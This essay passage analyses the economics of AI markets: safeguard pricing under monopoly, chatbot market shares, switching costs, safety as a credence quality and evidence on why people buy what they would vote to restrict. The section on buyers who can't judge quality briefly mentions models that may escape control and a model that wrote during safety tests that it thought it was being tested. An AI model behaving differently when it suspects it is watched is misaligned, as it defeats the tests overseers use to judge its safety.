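| What the company sells | Monthly price | Buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
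| Without the safeguard | $20 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Without the safeguard | $22 | 80 | $1,760 |
| With the safeguard | $20.50 | 100 | $1,850 |
| With the safeguard | $26 | 80 | $1,920 |

The safeguard is worth $330 in total to the users and would cost $200, but the company makes the most money without it. The company could raise the price by only $0.50 without losing any of its 100 users, because the safeguard is worth only that much to each of the twenty. It would lose those twenty if it charged what the safeguard is worth to the other eighty.

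If the number of buyers, q, stays the same, the company adds a feature when

q × m > c

where m is what the feature is worth to a marginal buyer and c is its total cost. The feature is worth having when q × a > c, where a is what it is worth to the average buyer. Here q × m is $50 and q × a is $330, so the safeguard passes the second test and fails the first.

A company can also add a feature that costs more than it is worth to its users. Suppose the twenty would each pay $4 for a flirtatious chatbot persona, the eighty would each pay $0.50, and the persona also costs $2 per user. It would be worth $120 in total and cost $200. But the company would still add it, because it could then charge all 100 users $22.50 and make $2,050.

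The company could earn more by selling two versions. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) analyses a monopolist that offers everyone the same menu of qualities and prices and lets each buyer choose. In the example, a $20 basic version and a $24 safeguarded one would bring in $2,160 after costs, so the eighty would get their safeguard. AI companies sell privacy this way. OpenAI, for instance, has trained its models on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, but not on business customers' data by default. Other safeguards don't come in two versions, however. For example, delaying a model for another month of safety tests makes every customer wait for it.

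If an equally good rival now sells the safeguarded chatbot for $23, the eighty will switch to it. They value it at $26, so they come out $3 ahead, compared with $2 for the basic version at $20. The first company might cut its price to win them back. But even if a price war drove the prices of both versions down to cost, the eighty would pay $2 extra for a safeguard worth $4 to them, and the twenty would buy the basic version and save the $2.

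Competition no longer supplies the safeguard if the people who benefit from it aren't customers. Suppose it protects the colleagues, patients and former partners whom users discuss with the chatbot, and is worth $330 to them but nothing to the users. A rival that included it would have to charge $2 more for a product its customers liked no better. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a purchase an *externality*. Some users might vote for a law requiring the safeguard, though none would pay for it themselves.

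### Market shares

Estimates of AI companies' market shares differ widely because researchers count different things. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports the data firm Sensor Tower's estimates of shares of the global AI assistant market, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts web and app sessions. For businesses, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by customers of Ramp, a provider of company cards and invoice payments. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites survey data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports which platform 162 organisations mainly use to run AI agents.

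| What the figures measure | Date | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market for AI assistants | May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | TechRadar |
| Sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81%, each rival under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Businesses paying each developer | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |
| Business market | Reported February 2026 | Anthropic about 33%, OpenAI 25%, Google about 20% | Nolan |
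| Main platform for AI agents | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |

ChatGPT could plausibly have both 46% of the market and 81% of the sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week is a user of both, but accounts for 70 ChatGPT sessions and one Gemini session a week. Visit counts may also miss people who use Google's AI inside its other products.

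On either measure, the chatbot market is highly concentrated. *Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, named partly after the same Albert Hirschman who wrote about exit and voice:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The Sensor Tower figures give a score of at least 3,000, and the session counts give at least 6,500.

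Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for AI during the month, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of "all businesses" paying for AI in September at more than half, which matches Ramp's figure of 55.9%. Ramp's customers are probably quicker to adopt software than the average American business, so the true share may be much lower.

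Market share also depends on whether it is measured by spending or by tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure and price AI use. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that, in Ramp's August figures, Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of tokens and 23% of spending. Businesses were paying about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Sol, presumably because they thought Fable 5 was better at something they needed.

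Perhaps ten companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train models near the frontier. That is few for a product with over a billion users, but more than the single seller in Spence's model.

### Can challengers keep the leaders in check?

A market with few companies can still serve buyers well if new ones can easily enter it. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig called such a market *contestable* in a 1982 book. In a perfectly contestable market, even a monopolist has to keep its prices low, because high prices would attract a competitor that could take its customers and then leave without losing its investment.

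The recent chatbot market partly fits this description. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia that Nolan cites. Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. The concentration index fell from about 5,000 to about 3,000, an unusually large change for one year. These estimates are rough, however. Sensor Tower's figures for May put Grok's share well below Claude's 10.3%.

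Prices are falling as well. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Some of this may be because buyers moved to cheaper models, but new competitors also push prices down. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October.

Many customers already use more than one AI service, which makes it easier to leave any of them. Apptopia found that one in five AI users had several apps. Ramp's figures imply that this is even more common among businesses. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI product, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. So at least 28.6% of its customers, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both.

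Buyers can also turn to *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. A hospital that doesn't trust OpenAI with patients' records can run such a model on its own computers. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters little for many tasks, so open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge for routine work.

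New companies can enter this market, but they have to spend huge sums on computing before their first sale and can't recover the money if their model fails. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's prospects partly to its "immense compute advantage", which a startup with a safer chatbot wouldn't have. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* points out that ChatGPT's competitors can also reach customers through the search engines, office software and operating systems they own. Google's gains may therefore owe as much to its control of Android and Search as to Gemini's quality.

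Small switching costs can also keep people with their current provider. In the worked example, the eighty users gained only $1 a month by moving to the rival. If each had to spend an hour moving saved conversations and learning a new app, and valued that hour at $20, they would need 20 months to break even. Companies can lower these costs when they want each other's customers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began helping people import what other chatbots had stored about them.

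Businesses that build their own software around a model need more than an hour to switch. Marshall found that 69% of the organisations that had OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 38% of those that had Anthropic's. Organisations that rely mainly on OpenAI's platform may have to rewrite and retest their agents before they can leave. Those with Anthropic's can probably leave more easily, because less of their work depends on it.

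According to TechRadar, consumers will still readily switch chatbots for better models, lower prices, useful integrations or even a company's politics. Customers can notice the first three within a week, and companies compete hard on them. This competition is good evidence that buyers will get capable, cheap AI, but weaker evidence that the AI will be private or safe.

### Clouds, chips and gatekeepers

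Most AI companies depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models, and its main competitors include Google and Amazon, which design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced of these chips. Developers without enough data centres rent computing power from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year. Chatbot users can quickly switch to another company, but that company may find it hard to change its cloud provider.

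The cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the investors confidential information about a competitor. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini.

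A company that controls an important app can also shut competitors out of it. Meta banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, then offered to let them back in for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their earlier access for up to three years while it investigates. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other giant companies would get free use of a service that European businesses pay for.

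MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that competitors didn't need WhatsApp. Meta had a point, since ChatGPT reached more than 1.1 billion monthly users mainly through its own app and website. But a small, lesser-known company may need WhatsApp much more than OpenAI does. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, justified acting early by saying that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026). Hutt would probably have recognised the argument, since he too expected the state to keep markets competitive.

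### AI inside products people already use

The order gives WhatsApp's users a choice of assistants, but it doesn't help those who want none. When Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in 2025, users could ignore the new button but not remove it. They could avoid it by leaving WhatsApp, but a person can't make their family, their child's school group and their plumber switch too, so someone who dislikes the assistant may still sensibly stay.

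A company that *bundles* AI, selling it as part of another product, can also charge for it. In late 2024 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its household Microsoft 365 subscriptions in Australia, which include Word and Excel, and raised the annual price of the personal plan from A$109 to A$159. Subscribers could keep the old plan without Copilot at the old price, but according to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, they learned of this only if they began to cancel. The regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to those who moved to the cheaper plan.

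Refusing Copilot was cheap and easy for anyone who knew how, but buyers couldn't see the option. Bundling also makes sales figures less informative. In Microsoft's accounts, an Australian who paid the extra A$50 because they needed Excel looks the same as one who wanted Copilot. If purchases are votes, Microsoft made a vote for spreadsheets also count as a vote for AI. Votes for candidates are hard to interpret for the same reason, since each candidate bundles positions on many issues.

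### Qualities that buyers can't judge

Economists divide a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can check *search qualities*, such as whether a chatbot has a voice mode, before paying. *Experience qualities*, such as whether the code it writes works, become clear with use. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities*, which a buyer can't judge even after use. A car owner whose mechanic replaces a part may never learn whether the old one was faulty.

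Model safety is largely a credence quality, one that users can't judge even from experience, because any one user rarely sees a serious failure. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations, and each user has 1,000 conversations a year. About 99% of users will see no dangerous failure that year, compared with 99.9% for a competitor that is ten times safer. Most users therefore can't tell from their own use which chatbot is safer. But with a billion users each, the first would fail dangerously about ten million times a year and the second about one million.

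Users have even less chance of judging the risk that a future model will escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. A company with careful safeguards and one that has merely been lucky will have the same record until something goes wrong. Tests before release can help, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during safety tests that it thought it was being tested.

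If buyers can't check a safeguard, they will pay less for it. In the worked example, suppose the eighty users believe with probability h that the rival's safeguard works. It is then worth only $4 × h to them, and they will switch at a price of $23 only if

22 + 4h − 23 > 22 − 20

which means that h must be above 0.75. With less trust than that, they stay with the company that offers no safeguard. A dishonest competitor could make things worse by advertising a safeguard it doesn't have. Customers would come to doubt every such claim, and the honest company would be paying $2 per user for something that no longer won it any business.

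Markets have ways to protect buyers who can't judge a product's safety themselves. Independent laboratories test electrical appliances, and the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to make them safe. Large business customers can ask an AI supplier for audits and make it promise compensation. But an ordinary subscriber can't inspect a model or negotiate a contract, and depends on someone else to check the model. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires outside audits. Market pressure on safety therefore depends on the political process it is supposed to back up.

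### Buyers who decide for other people

Many people encounter AI that someone else has bought. An employer may buy software that screens job applicants, and the applicants can't choose a different system unless they apply elsewhere. The employer wants software that saves time and finds good workers. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate hurts the employer, but it hurts the candidate much more.

Customer service is a growing example. Kharazian reports that in October, customer-support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. These teams may be buying chatbots to answer customers. A bank customer who hates talking to a chatbot can switch banks, but might have to give up a good mortgage rate. The bank will notice only if enough people leave, and it may not know why they left.

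Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the same spending. Developers can learn a great deal from these purchases about what programmers want from AI, but very little about what parents or people living near data centres want.

When a government buys an AI system, the people affected often can't switch to another provider. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of defrauding the state's unemployment insurance. The system was much simpler than today's AI, but claimants would be in the same position with a better one, because Michigan had no competing unemployment office. They had to rely on courts, journalists and legislators.

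Business and government buyers can also protect the public better than individual shoppers. A state that spends $100 million on AI can refuse to buy from a company that won't accept outside audits, and it can employ people who understand the results. Whether it does so depends on officials' priorities, which voters can influence only through elections in which AI purchasing is a very minor issue.

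### Whose money the companies need

Penny votes for AI are extremely unequal. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies in Ramp's data. If the data cover 85,000 businesses, that 1% is about 850 businesses. They are mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms with venture-capital investors. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm.

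If half of the top 1% of these businesses cancelled, the two developers would lose about 40% of this revenue. Losing half of the other 99% would cost them only about 10%. The 850 firms in the top 1% can therefore put much more pressure on the developers by threatening to leave than the rest can. These firms have reason to care about reliability and confidentiality, which many other people also want, but less reason to care whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

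Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but they still have some influence over OpenAI because the company needs an audience to sell advertisements and investors watch its user numbers closely. Nolan suggested in February that a falling market share could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public. A company that depends on investors' money may care more about losing customers than its current revenue alone would justify, because investors are paying for future customers.

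Companies sometimes want a customer for reasons other than revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. At that price, threatening to stop paying would have given an agency no leverage, though the companies presumably wanted the government's trust and later contracts. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were unusually high after OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War, but later fell back close to the average.

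Rapid growth makes such losses easier to bear. According to EconoTimes, people used the six largest chatbots in its comparison 37% more in September 2026 than a year earlier. If a company with 100 million customers attracted new ones at that rate, it could lose 20 million dissatisfied customers and still end the year with more than it started with.

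## Why people buy what they would vote to restrict

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, its use has kept growing even though concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT came out and has stayed high. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. About 92% of the parents had some experience of AI tools, and about 93% said their teenager did. In the main American sample, 77.6% agreed that AI would help their child now but worried about its long-term effects. The parents came from an online research platform, so they were probably more likely than average to have tried AI.

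Premise 5 is that buyers want what the public wants. This can be false when employers buy AI for other people, but with a billion users, buyers and the public overlap a great deal. Even so, many people seem to want different things when they shop than when they answer a pollster.

Some people who buy a product and would vote to restrict it are being consistent. A driver can want speed limits, and a ChatGPT user can want safety tests for new models. It is harder to explain why people buy a product they would vote to ban.

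### Cheap talk, two roles, or one small purchase

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. On this view, *stated preferences*, such as poll answers, are weaker evidence because people give up nothing by stating them. Someone can demand strict AI rules in a survey for free, while a subscriber may pay $20 a month to use AI. If polls are mostly unreliable for this reason, the growth of AI shows that deployment is already close to what people want.

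In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, a 1981 essay on environmental law, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community. Sagoff admits to saving $50 by fixing some traffic tickets, then helping to vote the corrupt judge out of office. "I love my car; I hate the bus", Sagoff writes, but still votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport. The essay quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who argued in 1963 that people's preferences in the market and in politics contradict each other, as if they belonged to separate people. If that is right, a ChatGPT subscription is no evidence of what the subscriber thinks the law should be.

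The philosopher Russell Keat agreed with much of this but doubted that the conflict is between people's roles as consumers and as citizens. In *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), he argues that a society can value both consumption and the protection of nature, and that its members have to settle conflicts between the two as citizens. A citizen could therefore vote for faster AI deployment on principle, for example because cheap tutoring would help poor children.

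Several of Sagoff's examples have a simpler explanation: one person's choice makes almost no difference. Sagoff speeds but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. A selfish driver could want both, since speeding works best when everyone else drives carefully. Sagoff also bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging a state senator to outlaw them. One shopper who returns bottles hardly reduces litter, but a law reduces it a lot. Olson saw the same obstacle to political campaigns, and economists call people who leave the cost or effort to others *free riders*. A free rider may sincerely want a law that makes everyone contribute, including the free rider.

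These explanations lead to different predictions. If people support a rule in polls only because answering commits them to nothing, that support should mostly vanish once the rule costs them money. If free riding is the reason, people should be willing to pay as long as everyone else has to.

### Eggs

California's votes on eggs are the best-known case of people voting to restrict what they buy. In November 2008, 63.5% of voters approved Proposition 2 (UC Law SF, 2008), which required farmers to give hens enough room to stand up, turn around and stretch their limbs, but did not explicitly ban cages. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop*, estimates that 90–95% of the eggs Californians were buying at the time came from small cages. Cage-free eggs cost about $1 (56%) more per dozen in American supermarkets, according to research cited by Bovay and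 Sumner (2013).

Ten years later, 62.7% of voters approved Proposition 12, which required cage-free egg production by the end of 2021 (UC Law SF (2018)). *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matched the results in 18,837 voting precincts with egg sales in nearby shops. In the average precinct, 62% voted yes, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free.

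Vukina and colleagues explain the gap as free riding. In their model, a shopper buys cage-free eggs if

λ > p₂ − p₁

where λ is what the shopper would pay to keep one dozen caged eggs off the market, and p₂ − p₁ is the extra price of cage-free eggs. The same person votes for a ban if

λ × (1 + N₁) > p₂ − p₁

where N₁ is the number of other shoppers who would otherwise buy a dozen caged eggs. For example, someone with a λ of 10 cents won't pay the average premium of $1.37 to spare the hens behind one dozen eggs. But if a ban also stopped 1,000 other people from buying caged eggs, it would be worth about $100 to this person and would still cost only $1.37.

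The model fits the main result, but it is hard to test against other explanations. Vukina and colleagues found that the gap was generally larger where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones, as the model predicts. But a higher price deters shoppers whatever their reasons for voting, so Sagoff's theory predicts this too. The model may also predict too much support for the ban. Because California has millions of other shoppers, the model implies that anyone who cared about hens even slightly should have voted yes.

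Another weakness of comparing ballots with shop sales is that voters and shoppers may be different people. A vegan, for example, can vote against cages but never buy eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by having the same people vote and shop, with real food and real money. Participants first chose between a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack with no animal products, and nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

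Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop* reports that about 80% of the people who chose a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. Ignorance about which eggs the snacks contained explained a little of this. But even when experimenters clearly labelled the eggs in each cookie, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the share of buyers who chose cage-free.

The experiment also tested free riding by varying the size of the groups. A ban affects more hens in a group of fifty people than in a group of five, so free riders should be more willing to vote for it in the larger group. The theory of *expressive voting* also predicts this, because one vote in fifty is less likely to decide the result, leaving people freer to vote for whatever feels virtuous. Paul and colleagues found the opposite, with a larger gap between votes and purchases in the small groups. Lusk reluctantly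 concludes that people may simply have different preferences when they vote, as Sagoff thought.

That conclusion rests on a narrow test, because a group of 50 people eating cookies is much closer in size to a group of five than to the 12 million people who voted on Proposition 12. The experiment also partly supports the cheap-talk view. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing after a ban. Some of them had probably voted for the ban and then declined to pay the higher price.

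People may also support a law because they expect someone else to pay for it. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical choices between donating to a cause and supporting government action on it. Most chose a combination, but close to 20% would vote for a law and not donate. *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association, reports that when asked why, most of this group said they wanted something done at other people's expense. Others thought government would do a better job than charities, or that taxes were a more practical way to raise the money.

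Polls on AI rules are open to the same doubt. A respondent who supports mandatory safety tests may assume that OpenAI will pay for them, when users could also face higher subscription prices or later releases. With an egg ban, voters can at least see the cost in the shelf price every week.

### What students would pay to switch off TikTok

Social media gives stronger evidence, because economists have asked users what they would pay for a product to disappear. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 and asked them to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three ways.

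| What the students valued | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Quitting when the researchers had also asked the other participants at their college to quit | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part at their college quitting, including themselves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The figures are averages. By the usual measure, shown in the first row, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users. But they would have paid $24 to spend the month without it if their fellow students went without it too.

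The researchers designed the questions so that students could lose out by lying. For the first row, a computer would pick a sum to offer a randomly chosen student. Before learning the offer, the student answered a series of yes-or-no questions (would you quit for $100? for $60?), and the deal would go through only if the offer was at least as high as the lowest sum they had accepted. A student who exaggerated might miss a payment they would have taken, and one who asked for too little might have to quit for less than the app was worth to them. The students would also have to upload screenshots to prove that they had stayed off the app.

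For the last row, one student would decide for everybody. Students first chose, with no money offered, whether all the participants should quit or carry on. Those who chose quitting then had to say whether they would still choose it if they would personally receive, for instance, $60 for having everyone carry on. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they had asked for, so the decider did not have to feel guilty about them.

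These results allow a rough calculation of how much of TikTok's value comes from not wanting to be left out. In the researchers' framework,

value of access = value of the product's existence + harm of being left out

For TikTok, the value of access is $55 and the value of its existence is −$24, so the harm of being left out must be about $79 a month. For Instagram, that harm is about $53. In effect, users valued access because it let them escape a harm that the app's popularity had created. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that among users who wished the platforms gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

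Averages hide disagreement among users, and whether most of them feel trapped depends on the platform and the question. On the last question, 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit, so the typical Instagram user preferred to keep the platform. The pattern reversed on an unpaid question, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferring a world without their platform. Perhaps many TikTok users wanted a month's break rather than a permanent one.

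The students' choices also had less at stake than they thought. The researchers had said they would carry out a campus-wide shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. In the Instagram experiment, students put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the app. A bigger problem is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study about quitting. Instagram users who refused were less likely than those who agreed to want a world without the app, though 39% of them still did.

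To check whether students were expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps such as Google Maps. Users still valued the apps when everyone would lose them together, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

Students would give up money to have TikTok switched off, which is hard to explain as talk with nothing at stake. Nor does explaining it require Sagoff's public-spirited citizen, since students could want TikTok gone purely for their own sake. The middle row of the table shows that the average user still wanted $39 to quit even when the researchers were asking other students to quit too. A voluntary pact would therefore tend to fail, because most people who had agreed to leave would be tempted to return.

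### Two students and a scholarship

AI can create the same kind of trap when people use it to compete. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a $1,000 scholarship that goes to whoever writes the better essay. If both use AI or neither does, each has an even chance. If only one uses it, that student wins. A student who uses AI also learns less, a loss each of them values at $200.

| | Ben writes alone | Ben uses AI |
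|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes alone** | Ana $500, Ben $500 | Ana $0, Ben $800 |
| **Ana uses AI** | Ana $800, Ben $0 | Ana $300, Ben $300 |

Ana does better with AI whatever Ben does. If he writes alone, she gets $800 instead of $500, and if he uses AI, she gets $300 instead of nothing. Ben is in the same position, so both use it and get $300 each, when they could have had $500 each by writing alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

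Each of the two students would pay up to $300 for access to AI and up to $200 for a rule that denied it to both of them. A company that sells AI to students will see only the $300 they would pay for access.

Now suppose they learn that relying on AI does twice as much damage to their education as they thought, costing each of them $400. Both will still use it, since each gets $600 instead of $500 if the other writes alone, and $100 instead of nothing if the other doesn't. But a rule against it is now worth $400 to each of them. Bad news about a product can therefore increase support for a ban even if everyone keeps using it.

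The trap depends on the prize being fixed and AI being harmful. If AI taught Ana and Ben to write better, both would gain from it even when they tied. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an American liberal arts college, found that students generally believed AI helped their learning. Groups with more positive beliefs used it more. Those students may use AI simply because they like it. They also said they would be 39 percentage points less likely to use it under an explicit ban than with no restrictions, though they might act differently if they expected nobody to check.

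### An experiment with parents

In their 2025 study of parents, Bursztyn and colleagues directly tested whether this kind of pressure raises demand for AI. They asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Each parent answered for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in 100 parents would receive either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on their answer for the scenario closest to the actual share.

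The parents' offers rose by about $11, or more than 60%, as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. In further experiments, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not rate it significantly better, and were no less likely to want it banned. This suggests that something other than a belief that popular AI must be good led parents to offer more.

The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. The other half heard only that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. The warning changed parents' beliefs about AI's effects but barely changed what they would pay. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44% to 57%.

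Ana and Ben's table predicts the increased support for a ban, but it also predicts that the bad news would lower what each of them would pay for AI from $300 to $100. The parents barely changed their offers, perhaps because they gave little weight to a distant harm while bidding for something their child could use that week. When the experiment was repeated without mentioning AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

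Parents' own explanations modestly support the idea of a trap. Some parents wanted AI banned for students but let their own teenager use it. When asked why, about 20% of them mentioned falling behind other children, which was the most common type of answer.

This is the best direct evidence on AI so far, but it has major weaknesses. The parents bid real money for the subscription, but they had nothing at stake when they answered the survey question about a ban, so some of the 57% may not have meant their answer. Each parent also saw all four levels of use together, and some may have raised their offers from one level to the next because they thought the study expected it. Only about half of the people who tried the question testing whether they understood the bidding got it right and could continue.

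Nobody seems to have asked people what they would pay to have AI switched off for their whole school or workplace, which would repeat the last step of the TikTok experiment. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how many AI users are trapped and how many are just worried.

### What a sale reveals

A purchase shows that the buyer would rather have a product at that price than go without it, assuming everyone else's choices stay the same. For a map app, that is nearly the same as wanting the product to exist. Much the same is probably true when someone uses AI to translate a letter from their landlord, since other people's use of AI doesn't put them at a disadvantage. In cases like these, sales are good evidence of public preferences, and better evidence than a poll that doesn't mention the price.

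Sales are much weaker evidence of public preferences when people use AI to compete for grades, jobs or promotions. An applicant who pays for AI help with a CV may think that hiring was fairer before everyone had it. A customer who wants a company to test its next model more carefully may also keep subscribing, because one cancellation would not change the tests. Premise 5 therefore holds for some uses of AI but not for others, and it fails for many of the things people most want governments to regulate.

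Polls and votes have the opposite weakness. They let people say what everyone should do, but usually without facing the cost. A large majority for AI safety rules is good evidence of the direction people want policy to take, but we can't infer much from it about how much they would pay for that policy. A poll could measure this better by asking, for example, whether respondents would support a testing law that raised the price of their own AI subscription by $5 a month.

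Refusing to buy a product can reveal more about a person's preferences than buying it. When a parent pays for an AI tutor that most of the class already uses, it is hard to tell whether they are enthusiastic about it or afraid their child will fall behind. A parent who refuses accepts that risk, and so probably objects strongly to the tutor.

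## Boycotts, complaints and how companies respond

If a parent refuses to pay for an AI tutor because they strongly object to it, the company sees only one fewer subscription. Its managers can't tell whether the parent disliked the tutor, thought it was too expensive or had never heard of it. Customers who want a company to change may have to say so as a group.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compares leaving with complaining as ways to make a failing organisation improve. When customers leave, managers learn only that something is wrong, whereas complaints can show them exactly what it is. But complaining takes more effort than leaving, and managers can ignore people who have nowhere else to go.

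Customers leaving is most effective at making a company improve when some react faster than others. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023) explains that those who leave first reveal a fault, while slower customers keep paying long enough for the company to fix it. If everyone left at once, the company might go bankrupt before it could improve.

Customers achieve little by switching companies when every company has the same fault. Suppose three chatbot makers all train their models on private conversations, and each month 5% of each company's users leave for one of the other two because of it. Each company gains about as many users as it loses, so no manager sees a problem. Hirschman worried that customers could spend years moving between equally bad companies when they could have been demanding something better. The same applies to any safety problem that all frontier developers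 share.

Easy exit can even make a poor service worse. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman tried to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. The businesses that would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the lost revenue mattered little to the railways' managers, who had government subsidies. Hirschman thought public schools could decline in the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

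In Spence's model of monopoly, the customers who care most about quality stay because there is no rival. Once a better but more expensive alternative exists, they may be the first to leave. For example, an OpenAI subscriber who cares strongly about privacy can cancel and run an open-weight model at home. OpenAI then loses the subscription and a customer who could have made well-informed complaints.

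Customers complain more when they have fewer alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that people sent more tweets to major American airlines when punctuality got worse, especially in markets that one airline dominated. On this evidence, a market as concentrated as the one for chatbots should produce a lot of complaints.

*Loyalty*, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes customers stay and complain when they could leave. Companies have the most reason to listen to loyal customers who might still leave. A boycott combines exit with voice, because boycotters stop buying but offer to return if the company changes.

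### How often boycotts succeed

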